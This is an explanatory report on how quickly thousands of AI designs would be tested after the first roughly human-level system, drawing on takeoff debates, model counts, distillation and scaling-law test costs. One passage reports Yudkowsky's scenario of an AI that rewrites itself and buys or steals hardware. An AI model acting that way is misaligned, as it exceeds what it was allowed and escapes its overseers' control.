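# How quickly thousands of tested designs would follow the first roughly human-level AI, and how specialised hardware changes the pace

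## The claim, where it comes from, and what an estimate needs

Roughly human-level AI is a system that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Writers on the future of AI have argued since the 1960s about how fast things would move once such a system existed, but most of that argument concerns how intelligent the machines would become. A narrower question is how many other designs people and machines would try after the first one worked, and how long they would take to test thousands. The answer matters for planning because the first system may stay typical for years or be out of date within months.

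The claim that thousands of designs would follow quickly depends on four steps. Investors see from the first system near human level that such AI can be built, so they put in more money. Developers spend it on more chips and on chips better suited to AI. Those chips make each trial cheaper and faster. Developers then run far more trials, testing thousands of designs. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. Investors may have already put in the money, new chips may take years to make, a cheap trial may reveal little about how a design behaves at full size, and developers may run short of ideas worth trying.

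### Training, architecture, chip, FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. This pattern, called the architecture, determines which numbers combine with which, in what order, and how much earlier text the network can use.

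Training sets the values of a network's parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. The training method is everything a developer chooses about this procedure, such as the data, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the parameters.

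A chip is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Many developers use graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and people measure the computation used in training in FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second does about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for a hundred days do about 8.6 × 10^25.

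### Good and Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, put forward an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to develop explosively from there and guessed 1978, which was badly wrong. His order of events is more interesting than his date, because the first job he gave the machine was to design a cheaper successor.

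His better-known argument came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Good also thought that the machine would have to do a great many things in parallel, even with components perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. His guess about parallelism has held up better than the 1978 date.

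Good's argument starts from a machine far better than people that does the designing itself. The claim about thousands of designs requires only a machine about as good as people, and investors and engineers who react to it. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher sceptical of the larger thesis, describes that thesis as a progression from self-improving agents to agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. A reader can share his doubts and still expect a burst of new designs, because investment alone would fund many of them.

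The investors come in with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) writes progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains how he applied the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. Optimisation power would probably rise once AI reached human level, because the new abilities would attract interest and investment. Hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. Crossover, Bostrom's term for the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, comes later.

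Grace used an example to illustrate how far off crossover can be. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Nearly all the extra effort before crossover therefore has to come from outside, from people with budgets. The first three steps of the chain describe this period.

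Grace did not think Bostrom's argument for a fast transition held. A commenter on her guide objected to the part about hardware, arguing that a project nearing human level would already have bought any hardware that was cheap and useful, so there is no reason to expect a supply of it to remain unused when the project succeeds. Grace also looked for evidence that money speeds up technical progress. She chose renewable energy as a test case before she knew the results, and found surprisingly little relation between public funding, which jumped in the early 1980s, and measures of technical progress. Another reader responded with the example of genome sequencing, where costs fell after the Human Genome Project brought in money.

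Two cases do not settle much, but they show that the number of trials and the amount of progress are separate quantities. Funding pays for trials, which may or may not produce progress. An estimate of how many designs developers test includes failed trials, so the renewable-energy case is weaker evidence against the claim than against Bostrom's argument. One reader of the chapter asked why the relation should be a quotient, since Bostrom had introduced it only as one that rises with effort and falls with difficulty. The ratio helps sort considerations but does not produce a number.

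### Early and late breakthroughs

Whether spare hardware exists when the first system works may depend on the date. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discussed a common forecast of the time, that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would bring human-level software within about two decades. Sandberg summarised their argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

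If hardware is the obstacle, human-level AI appears about as soon as any computer can run it, on a machine close to the largest a project can afford. Its builders have little computing power left for more copies, and growth can then go no faster than the supply of new hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for decades while researchers look for the right ideas. By the time they find them, the world has far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. An early breakthrough, made while hardware is expensive, therefore leads to slower growth than a late one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that is both late and smooth.

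Sandberg, writing in 2010, leaned towards software as the obstacle. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had shown no comparable gain. He suspected that the work was serial. Ten thousand people researching for one year probably cannot match a thousand researching for ten, because each experiment takes time and the next step has to wait for its result. Since 2010, the evidence has moved towards hardware. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that scaling laws, which are measured relationships between computing and performance, have held with some regularity. Sandberg's point about serial work, discussed further below, does not depend on the older evidence.

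The spare computing is usually called hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short forum post, reports that researchers use several definitions and suggests one based on how quickly the largest training runs could grow. Here, hardware overhang means computing that already exists, or that a developer can buy at once, when the software that could use it arrives.

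Even so, it matters a great deal what the spare computing is used for. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argued that the hardware needed to train a human-level language model could afterwards run millions of copies of it at once. If that is about right, even an early breakthrough on scarce hardware would leave enough computing to run a huge number of copies, but not to run many full-scale tests. Machines that took three months to train the first model will take about three months to train a rival with the same amount of computing, and they can train only one at a time. Millions of copies proposing designs would only lengthen the queue for the machines. However, the same machines could test a great many designs in a week if each test needed little computing.

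Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion therefore holds up well for designs tested at full size and less well for everything else. People have since used it in policy arguments too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a case that gradual progress is safer, and that it is more likely if human-level AI comes soon.

### Christiano's gradual view and Yudkowsky's abrupt one

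In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a gradual course. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already change the world a great deal. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Although he calls this takeoff "slow", it involves large effects from AI sooner than the abrupt view does. His view implies that by the time a system reaches human level, investors will already have paid for the chips and factories, and developers will already have worked through many designs. The number of designs would keep climbing steeply, but the climb would have no clear starting point. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate, Christiano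 still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a jump. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sorted the possibilities by k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics, which here means the return on each improvement that a system reinvests in improving itself. If k is below one, progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, AI and the world economy speed up together, quickly but with some time for people to react. If it is far above one, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals existing hardware instead of waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argued for the third case, mainly from human evolution, without a measurement of k. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect.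 His main example is chimpanzees. Another is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. He thought investment could also jump, since a slightly worse AI might not produce the exciting result that persuades a company to spend $100 million on scaling it up.

For the purpose of counting designs, the disagreement is largely about when spending rises. If it rises steeply for years before human-level AI, the first two steps of the chain will have partly happened by then, and a forecaster who adds another surge afterwards counts the same money twice. On Yudkowsky's view, the interval could end before any new factory opened, so only existing chips would matter.

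### What counts as a design

Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million GPU hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million GPU hours, about an eleventh as many, on less powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives these figures and credits several algorithmic improvements for the difference. Multi-headed latent attention compresses what the network stores about earlier text. A mixture of experts sends each piece of text through only part of the network. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers.

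The number of new designs in DeepSeek-V3 depends on what counts as a design. Counting whole recipes gives one, while counting ingredients gives three, of which two are changes of architecture and one is a change of training method. Counting paradigms, or basic approaches to building AI, gives zero, because both models are neural networks that learned to predict text. If every fine-tuned copy counts, meaning every model trained a little further for a particular job, a developer could pass a thousand designs without a new idea.

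From here on, a design means a distinct way of building an AI system, whether an architecture, a training method, or a combination of the two. DeepSeek-V3 counts as one design. A fine-tuned copy of it is a variant and does not count, nor does a rival's reproduction of a known recipe. These exclusions could remove many systems from the count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if innovations are easy to replicate, a second developer catches up soon after the first one's breakthrough. A forecaster who counted companies or releases would then record many new designs where there had been only one. A new paradigm is a much bigger change than a new design, so a claim about thousands of designs is no reason to expect thousands of paradigms.

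### What counts as a test

A small-scale test trains and measures a design using a small fraction of the computing used for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. A full-scale test uses as much computing as the frontier model, which can be many thousands of times more. A small-scale test is not always an adequate substitute. Epoch AI's discussion of DeepSeek-V3 supports the idea that the benefits of some algorithmic advances appear only at large scale.

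Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how AI could speed up its own development, allows for a related difficulty in his estimates. The most important experiments may be those close to frontier size, and growth in computing has not made more of those possible, because frontier models have grown too. If a developer's research computing grows tenfold and frontier models also need ten times as much computing to train, the developer can run ten times as many small tests of a fixed size but only as many full-scale tests as before. A forecaster who extrapolates from the small tests to "thousands of tested designs", and then takes these to be frontier models, would be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

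"Tested" here means trained and measured for capability unless the text mentions safety, because the word can also mean checked for safety. Quotations often omit the condition Good attached to his last invention, but the computer scientist Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity* (1993): the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Checking whether a design meets that condition takes people and time after training has ended. Sandberg feared that a sudden breakthrough would leave little time for this work and strong incentives to skimp on it. The number of designs checked for safety could therefore lag well behind the number measured for capability.

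### What counts as roughly human level

The estimate's starting date depends on where this threshold is set. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The large expert survey they cite used stricter tests. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same milestone could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years.

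With a loose threshold for "roughly human-level", counting starts early, when developers have fewer chips and people still do most of the research, so the next thousand designs take longer. With a strict threshold, counting starts later, when AI systems can do much of the testing, so the next thousand come quickly. By then, though, developers will already have tried a great many designs. Forecasters who agree about the chips and experiments can therefore publish very different intervals if they use different thresholds.

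As of October 2026, the best AI systems match or beat skilled people on many well-defined tasks, but whether they are roughly human-level overall is disputed. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues still treated AGI as a future development, and reported that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put it in the 2030s. They also noted that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the date. Test scores do not settle whether current systems qualify, because systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark's scale within two years of its release, and some test material has leaked into training data. This report defines human-level AI as AI that can do most cognitive work at a skilled person's level. By that definition, the best systems look close in some fields but not overall.

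### The formula

One relation connects all of these quantities:

designs tested per year = the smaller of (research computing per year ÷ computing per test) and (designs that people and AI systems can propose and run per year)

Research computing is the computing a developer uses for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Investment and specialised chips affect how much of it there is. Computing per test depends on whether the test is small or full-scale. The second bracket covers every step other than computing: having the idea, writing the code, starting the run and reading the result.

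As an illustration with invented round numbers, suppose developers have 10^27 FLOP a year for research, and their staff and AI systems can propose and run 2,000 designs a year.

| Kind of test | FLOP per test | Tests the computing allows | Designs staff and AI can run | Designs tested per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale | 10^22 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Intermediate | 10^24 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
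| Full-scale | 5 × 10^26 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Doubling the chips doubles the full-scale figure from two to four but doesn't change the small-scale figure, which is limited by the number of researchers. Ten times as many AI researchers would raise the small-scale figure to 20,000 but wouldn't change the full-scale one. Better chips therefore lead to more designs only where computing is the scarcer input, and a forecaster has to establish that before multiplying. Which input would be scarcer once AI does the research is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of computing for experiments as one of the strongest objections to very fast progress in software, and concludes that there is a good chance the shortage would limit progress only in the late stages.

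The formula leaves out what is learned from one round of tests to the next. A round is one cycle of proposing designs, testing them and studying the results. If a round takes a month, 2,000 tests a year fall into twelve batches of about 167, and each batch can draw on the results of all the earlier ones. If a round takes six months, the same 2,000 tests fall into two batches of 1,000, and only the second can draw on results from that year. This is Sandberg's point about serial work again. Economists make the related point that adding researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns, partly because they duplicate each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this in its model as the "stepping on toes effect".

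A forecaster converts the rate into an interval by adding up the designs tested each year, allowing for growth in the inputs, until the total reaches the target. If the inputs in the table stay constant, testing 3,000 designs takes eighteen months at small scale, three years at intermediate scale, and 1,500 years at full scale.

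## Counting the designs that followed earlier breakthroughs

People have counted some of the designs that followed earlier AI breakthroughs. These counts give the estimate a starting rate, before any adjustment for more money or better chips, but they vary enormously depending on what is counted as a design. About ten other models of GPT-4's size appeared in the year after its release, whereas users posted some 550 modified copies of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone could download, online in the week after its release.

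### GPT-4 and models of its size

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the first rival with a serious claim to match it, that December, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Matching GPT-4 therefore took nine to twelve months, and both companies were already training large models when it was released.

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about half of its estimate for GPT-4. The list has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. About ten others had been released one year after GPT-4, and about 25 after two years. A later Epoch AI table gives estimates above the threshold for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, which brings the total to 36 models by September 2025. The total after three years, in March 2026, must be higher, because the table has no training estimate for most of the leading closed models released since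 September. Epoch also found 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch estimated training compute from test scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

These 33 models represent fewer than 33 distinct designs, though outsiders can't tell how many while developers keep their architectures secret. Epoch left out fine-tuned copies, but the models still come from only twelve developers, and eight are OpenAI's. OpenAI built two of those eight, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Three of the 33 models generate video. The other thirty are language models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch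 listed it.

A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP also becomes easier to cross over time. It was near the frontier in 2023, but Epoch's rough estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10^26, over twenty times GPT-4's figure. Only three models across the two Epoch sources have estimates above 10^26. A forecaster interested only in full-scale tests would therefore count fewer than 36.

The same list is too short for a forecaster who wants to count systems as capable as GPT-4, because later developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing, and a count by computing misses their models. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's computing, so it falls below the list's threshold, but it scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Several other Chinese models also fall below the threshold but outscore GPT-4.

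Lowering the compute threshold increases the number of models counted, but less than proportionally. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^25. Two models had passed it in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 that probably had. Around twenty had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, so the lower threshold gives a count of released models six to eleven times as high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the top of that range, nearly six years after GPT-4, is well short of a thousand.

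### Reasoning models after o1

The second case went faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Cloutier and colleagues ran both on a set of benchmarks from that period and found that R1 scored 12.1 points lower. DeepSeek's updated version closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outsiders could use but not download, in March.

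R1 also took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and guesses ten times as much for o1. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. That would be extremely fast, but a private reproduction is still far from a released product.

By September 2025, a year after o1, Epoch's table of models listed at least a dozen with this kind of training, from six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The method became standard during the second year, so a separate count was no longer very informative, and the third year has only just begun.

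R1 also drew in companies that had stayed out. Baidu published no models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in 2024 and over 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as before, according to Hugging Face (2026). The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese laboratories only began building large models after DeepSeek's success. Many needed about six months to get near the best downloadable models. A visible success persuaded others to pay for their own attempts, which is the first step of the chain, but most of what they built was the same kind of system.

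### AlexNet, and a breakthrough without followers

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identified objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. A rival beat AlexNet's result in 2013, and by then most entrants had switched to the same kind of network. The organisers counted 24 teams that year and 36 in 2014. In 2015 a Microsoft team brought the error below 4% with a network of 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

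Several of these successors were new architectures, so they count as designs under the strict definition. AlexNet had taken under a week to train on two graphics cards sold for video games, so any university group could run a full-scale test without raising money first.

| Breakthrough | First system | First rival | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of GPT-4's size | March 2023 | December 2023 to March 2024 | about 10 | about 25 | at least 35 |
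| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 (close), March 2025 (level or better) | at least 12 | most leading models | not yet reached |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2013 | 24 teams | 36 teams | no comparable count |

The rows count different things, and the third counts teams rather than designs. They agree on the order of magnitude, which is dozens.

Breakthroughs are not always followed by similar designs. DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used more than ten times as much computing as any earlier model. Epoch AI found no later game-playing model at that scale, and the next model of any kind to reach it was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. This shows that technical success alone doesn't guarantee successors. But AlphaGo is probably a poor guide to what would follow a human-level system, which would have an enormous market, because there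 was no obvious market for playing Go better.

### Variants by the thousand

Fine-tuned copies of a model can appear within days of its release. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with open weights, meaning anyone could download and alter its parameters. Meta reported that within days developers had shared more than 600 derivative models on Hugging Face, including a medical version that researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL finished within 24 hours. After R1's release in January 2025, fdaudens, a Hugging Face user who tracked the downloads, found about 550 new models in seven days. By 2 February, not quite two weeks after the release, fdaudens had counted more than 800.

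Llama models had more than 60,000 derivatives by August 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. By the end of the year Meta put the figure above 85,000, over five times the number in January, which is an average of at least 185 new derivatives a day. Alibaba's Qwen family has since kept up a similar pace for longer. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July. At that rate, a thousand variants appear in less than a week and five thousand in about a month.

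Variants reach the thousands within weeks or months, while models of GPT-4's size reached only dozens in years. The number of variants gives some support to the claim that thousands of systems will follow the first human-level AI, provided that its developer lets people download the parameters, but it is very little evidence of how many designs will follow.

Much of it is repackaging. The R1 derivatives in that first week were mostly quantised versions, which store the same parameters as shorter, less exact numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantising a model doesn't create a new design. The total also depends heavily on who counts. Hugging Face's spring report listed 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model that uploaders had tagged with the name. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026), about double the figure Hugging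 Face published the same month.

Lambert and Brand (2026) use a stricter count in *The ATOM Report*, a study of who builds and uses open language models. They include a derivative only if its parent is on their own list of leading models and people have downloaded the derivative more than five times. They exclude re-uploads in the file formats that people use to run models on their own computers. Even with these filters, they found a jump in June 2024 that was mostly spam. An upload also doesn't prove that its maker measured the result, and a model counts as a test only if someone measured it.

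Their count of parent models may be more useful. The list has about 1,500 entries and covers every prominent open language model since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That is on the order of thousands in a little over three years. But developers publish each model in many sizes and versions, and Qwen3 alone accounts for 66 entries. If a typical design had ten versions, to pick a number purely for illustration, the 1,500 entries would represent about 150 designs.

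A model can have features of both a variant and a new design. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving an existing model a new kind of training, so it resembles a variant in its origin but is a new design in its training method. The same may be true of a few of the hundred thousand Qwen derivatives, but finding them would require reading how each one was made, because the totals don't separate them.

### How far open-weight models lag

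Speed can also be measured by how long the best follower takes to catch up. The evidence for this is better than for the number of followers, because researchers can test open-weight and closed models side by side. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. The dated summaries in its *Open-weight models* give a lag of about three months in October 2025 and longer lags for particular skills: about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven for finding and exploiting flaws in software. In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models, open or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

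Cloutier and colleagues report that the time taken to match a leading model is halving with each generation of AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly seventeen months after that model went on sale to developers. Matching o1 took eight and a half months, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

Three intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. In the third generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and an open model took six months to beat it. Using GPT-5.2 instead, the lag shrinks by less than a third. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four over the past year. Cloutier and colleagues also say they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3 for daily work, because developers can tune a model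 to public benchmarks. For planning, a lag of four to seven months looks like a safer assumption than continued halving.

This means that a rival system would probably appear within the first year, but it does not mean that a large number would.

### Publication, copying and distillation

Followers save time because they start with an idea that works and skip the leader's failed attempts. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to make others put in the effort. Epoch compares this to runners after the first four-minute mile. When DeepMind presented its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, academics knew the outline of its architecture but few details. Within seven months, a small team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%.

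Published designs are easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described much of its method, but not the training data. Within about a week, engineers at Hugging Face set out to rebuild the missing parts (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model*, 2025). By March their chief scientist, Thomas Wolf, told Tech Brew (2025) that DeepSeek's claims had held up. By then the weekend project had become a long-term one, so even a well-documented design takes some work to reproduce. When a developer publishes nothing, some of the knowledge still spreads as researchers change jobs or gossip.

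In Epoch's example, a rival that knew the whole recipe on release day would still need perhaps three months for the training run. Rivals rarely know the whole recipe. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Chinese developers that follow the frontier closely, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation is a more direct method, in which the follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. (In the original, narrower sense, the follower also needs the probabilities that the strong model gave to every possible next word.) DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller Qwen models. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest distilled model 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, 28.9%. Outsiders immediately began distilling R1 too. In January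 2025, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described a public set of 17,000 R1 answers and predicted many more such sets.

Companies also accuse each other of distilling without permission. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had all trained on answers from its Claude models, and it attributed at least ten million exchanges to MiniMax. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times. It works best for narrow skills, and a follower that wants broad reasoning ability must still do much of the trial-and-error training itself.

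Distillation brings rival models sooner but makes them less distinct. A developer that distils a leading model into a standard architecture gains that model's abilities without trying a new way of building AI. Open-weight models follow the leaders quickly partly because distillation lets their developers skip design work, so their short lag is weaker evidence for thousands of designs than it seems.

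### Where the counts mislead

Measuring from release dates leaves out part of the interval. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training, so counting from the end of training would add about seven months to its lead, minus whatever time its rivals spent on their own checks before release. According to ChinaTalk, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and still no open model came close to it in the months after November 2023.

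Unreleased designs are a bigger omission. Epoch's essay notes that experiments use most of the computing at AI developers, and nearly all of those experiments stay inside the company. Developers may have run thousands or tens of thousands of small-scale tests to produce thirty-six released models. The published counts give a minimum for full-scale tests but almost no information about small ones, so a forecaster who takes "dozens in three years" as the pace of all testing will guess far too low. Treating the Hugging Face totals as counts of designs would overestimate the pace by a factor of a thousand or more.

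In all three cases, people also had to do the work of reproducing the breakthrough. GPT-4 could not replace an engineer trying to reproduce it. A human-level system could do much of that work for anyone with access to it, which would shorten the lag. But its owner could refuse access, and rivals would then lose both its help and the answers they need for distillation. Epoch raises this possibility for today's strongest models. A developer that withheld its system would try many of the next designs on its own machines, where nobody outside could count them.

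## Estimating how much computing one test takes

In the formula for designs tested per year, the computing that one test takes can vary by a factor of several billion. A developer can try a new architecture by training a frontier model with it, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or by training a tiny model for a few hours on one chip. In practice developers start with small models, use the results to predict how a large one would perform, and run larger tests only when the prediction looks good. How many designs they can try depends on how small a test can be and still usefully predict a large model's performance.

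### From small models to a prediction

The method relies on scaling laws. For a given design, a language model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls along a fairly smooth curve as training uses more computing. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing used in training and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer added, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit a and b to their results. The exponent, b, sets how steeply the loss falls.

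A test starts with a small version of the new design and an equally small version of a known design, the baseline. Both must get the same amount of computing, or one could win just by doing more arithmetic. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, therefore used less training text for designs that needed more computing per token (a word or part of a word). The model that needed the least computing per token trained on 15 billion tokens, and others trained on as few as 13.5 billion.

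The researchers then repeat the training at several sizes. At each size they retune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, because bad tuning can make a good design look poor. They fit a curve to each design's results, extend both curves to the size they care about, and estimate how much computing each design would need to reach the same loss. The baseline's computing divided by the new design's is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new design matches the baseline with half the computing. If the gain looks worthwhile, they train the design again at larger sizes to check the prediction.

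*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study past progress. It compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Its Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. It set L∞ at 1.9, fitted curves to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023 models.

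Long extrapolations magnify small errors. If the fitted exponent is 5% too high, a prediction for a model with a thousand times the computing has an error equivalent to a 1.4-fold change in computing. Over a millionfold gap, the error is equivalent to a doubling. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured were worth less than a 1.5-fold increase in computing. Some of the error cancels when researchers test both designs in the same way, but the rest can still hide a modest improvement.

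### A cost ladder

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was Epoch AI's 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Frontier runs may well have grown since, in which case every step of the ladder below would rise in proportion. The dollar figures assume a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second that costs $2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general rate for Nvidia's H100. They also assume that training uses 40% of the peak speed, as *Compute Forecast* does in AI 2027, a scenario of fast AI progress.

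| Size of test | FLOP | Approximate cost | Tests for the price of one frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale | 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | 1 |
| 10% | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | 10 |
| 1% | 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | 100 |
| 0.1% | 5 × 10^23 | $700,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 5 × 10^22 | $70,000 | 10,000 |
| One millionth | 5 × 10^20 | $700 | 1,000,000 |

Fitting a curve takes several runs, but the smaller ones add little computing. If a developer trains a design at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of frontier size, the largest run uses 90% of the total. Retuning can add much more, since trying five learning rates at the largest size multiplies the total nearly fivefold.

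Developers don't have to test every design at every scale. Suppose one tests 1,000 designs, each with 0.01% of the computing used in a frontier run, then the best hundred at 0.1%, the best ten at 1% and the winner at 10%. Each stage takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole programme takes 2 × 10^26, or 40% of a frontier run. That averages 0.04% of a frontier run per design, four times as much as the first test alone. Testing all thousand at full size would take 2,500 times as much computing as this programme. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing a thousand designs could take a few months or require more computing than the world can supply.

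### What mass testing has cost

Automated searches through architectures go back at least to 2016, when Zoph and Le published an early form of neural architecture search. In this method a program picks combinations from a menu that people have drawn up. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the method because the program selects designs without inventing any. The method also makes large counts easy to reach, since ten options at each of five places in a network give 100,000 combinations, all made from the same fifty options.

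Xu and colleagues replaced the menu with language models in a system called ASI-ARCH. One agent proposes an architecture and writes the code, another trains and measures it, and a third analyses the result to inform the next proposal. The researchers applied the system to linear attention, a family of architectures that store earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. ASI-ARCH tested 1,773 designs as very small models. Of the 1,350 that beat an existing architecture called DeltaNet, the researchers retested about 150 with larger models and five with even larger ones.

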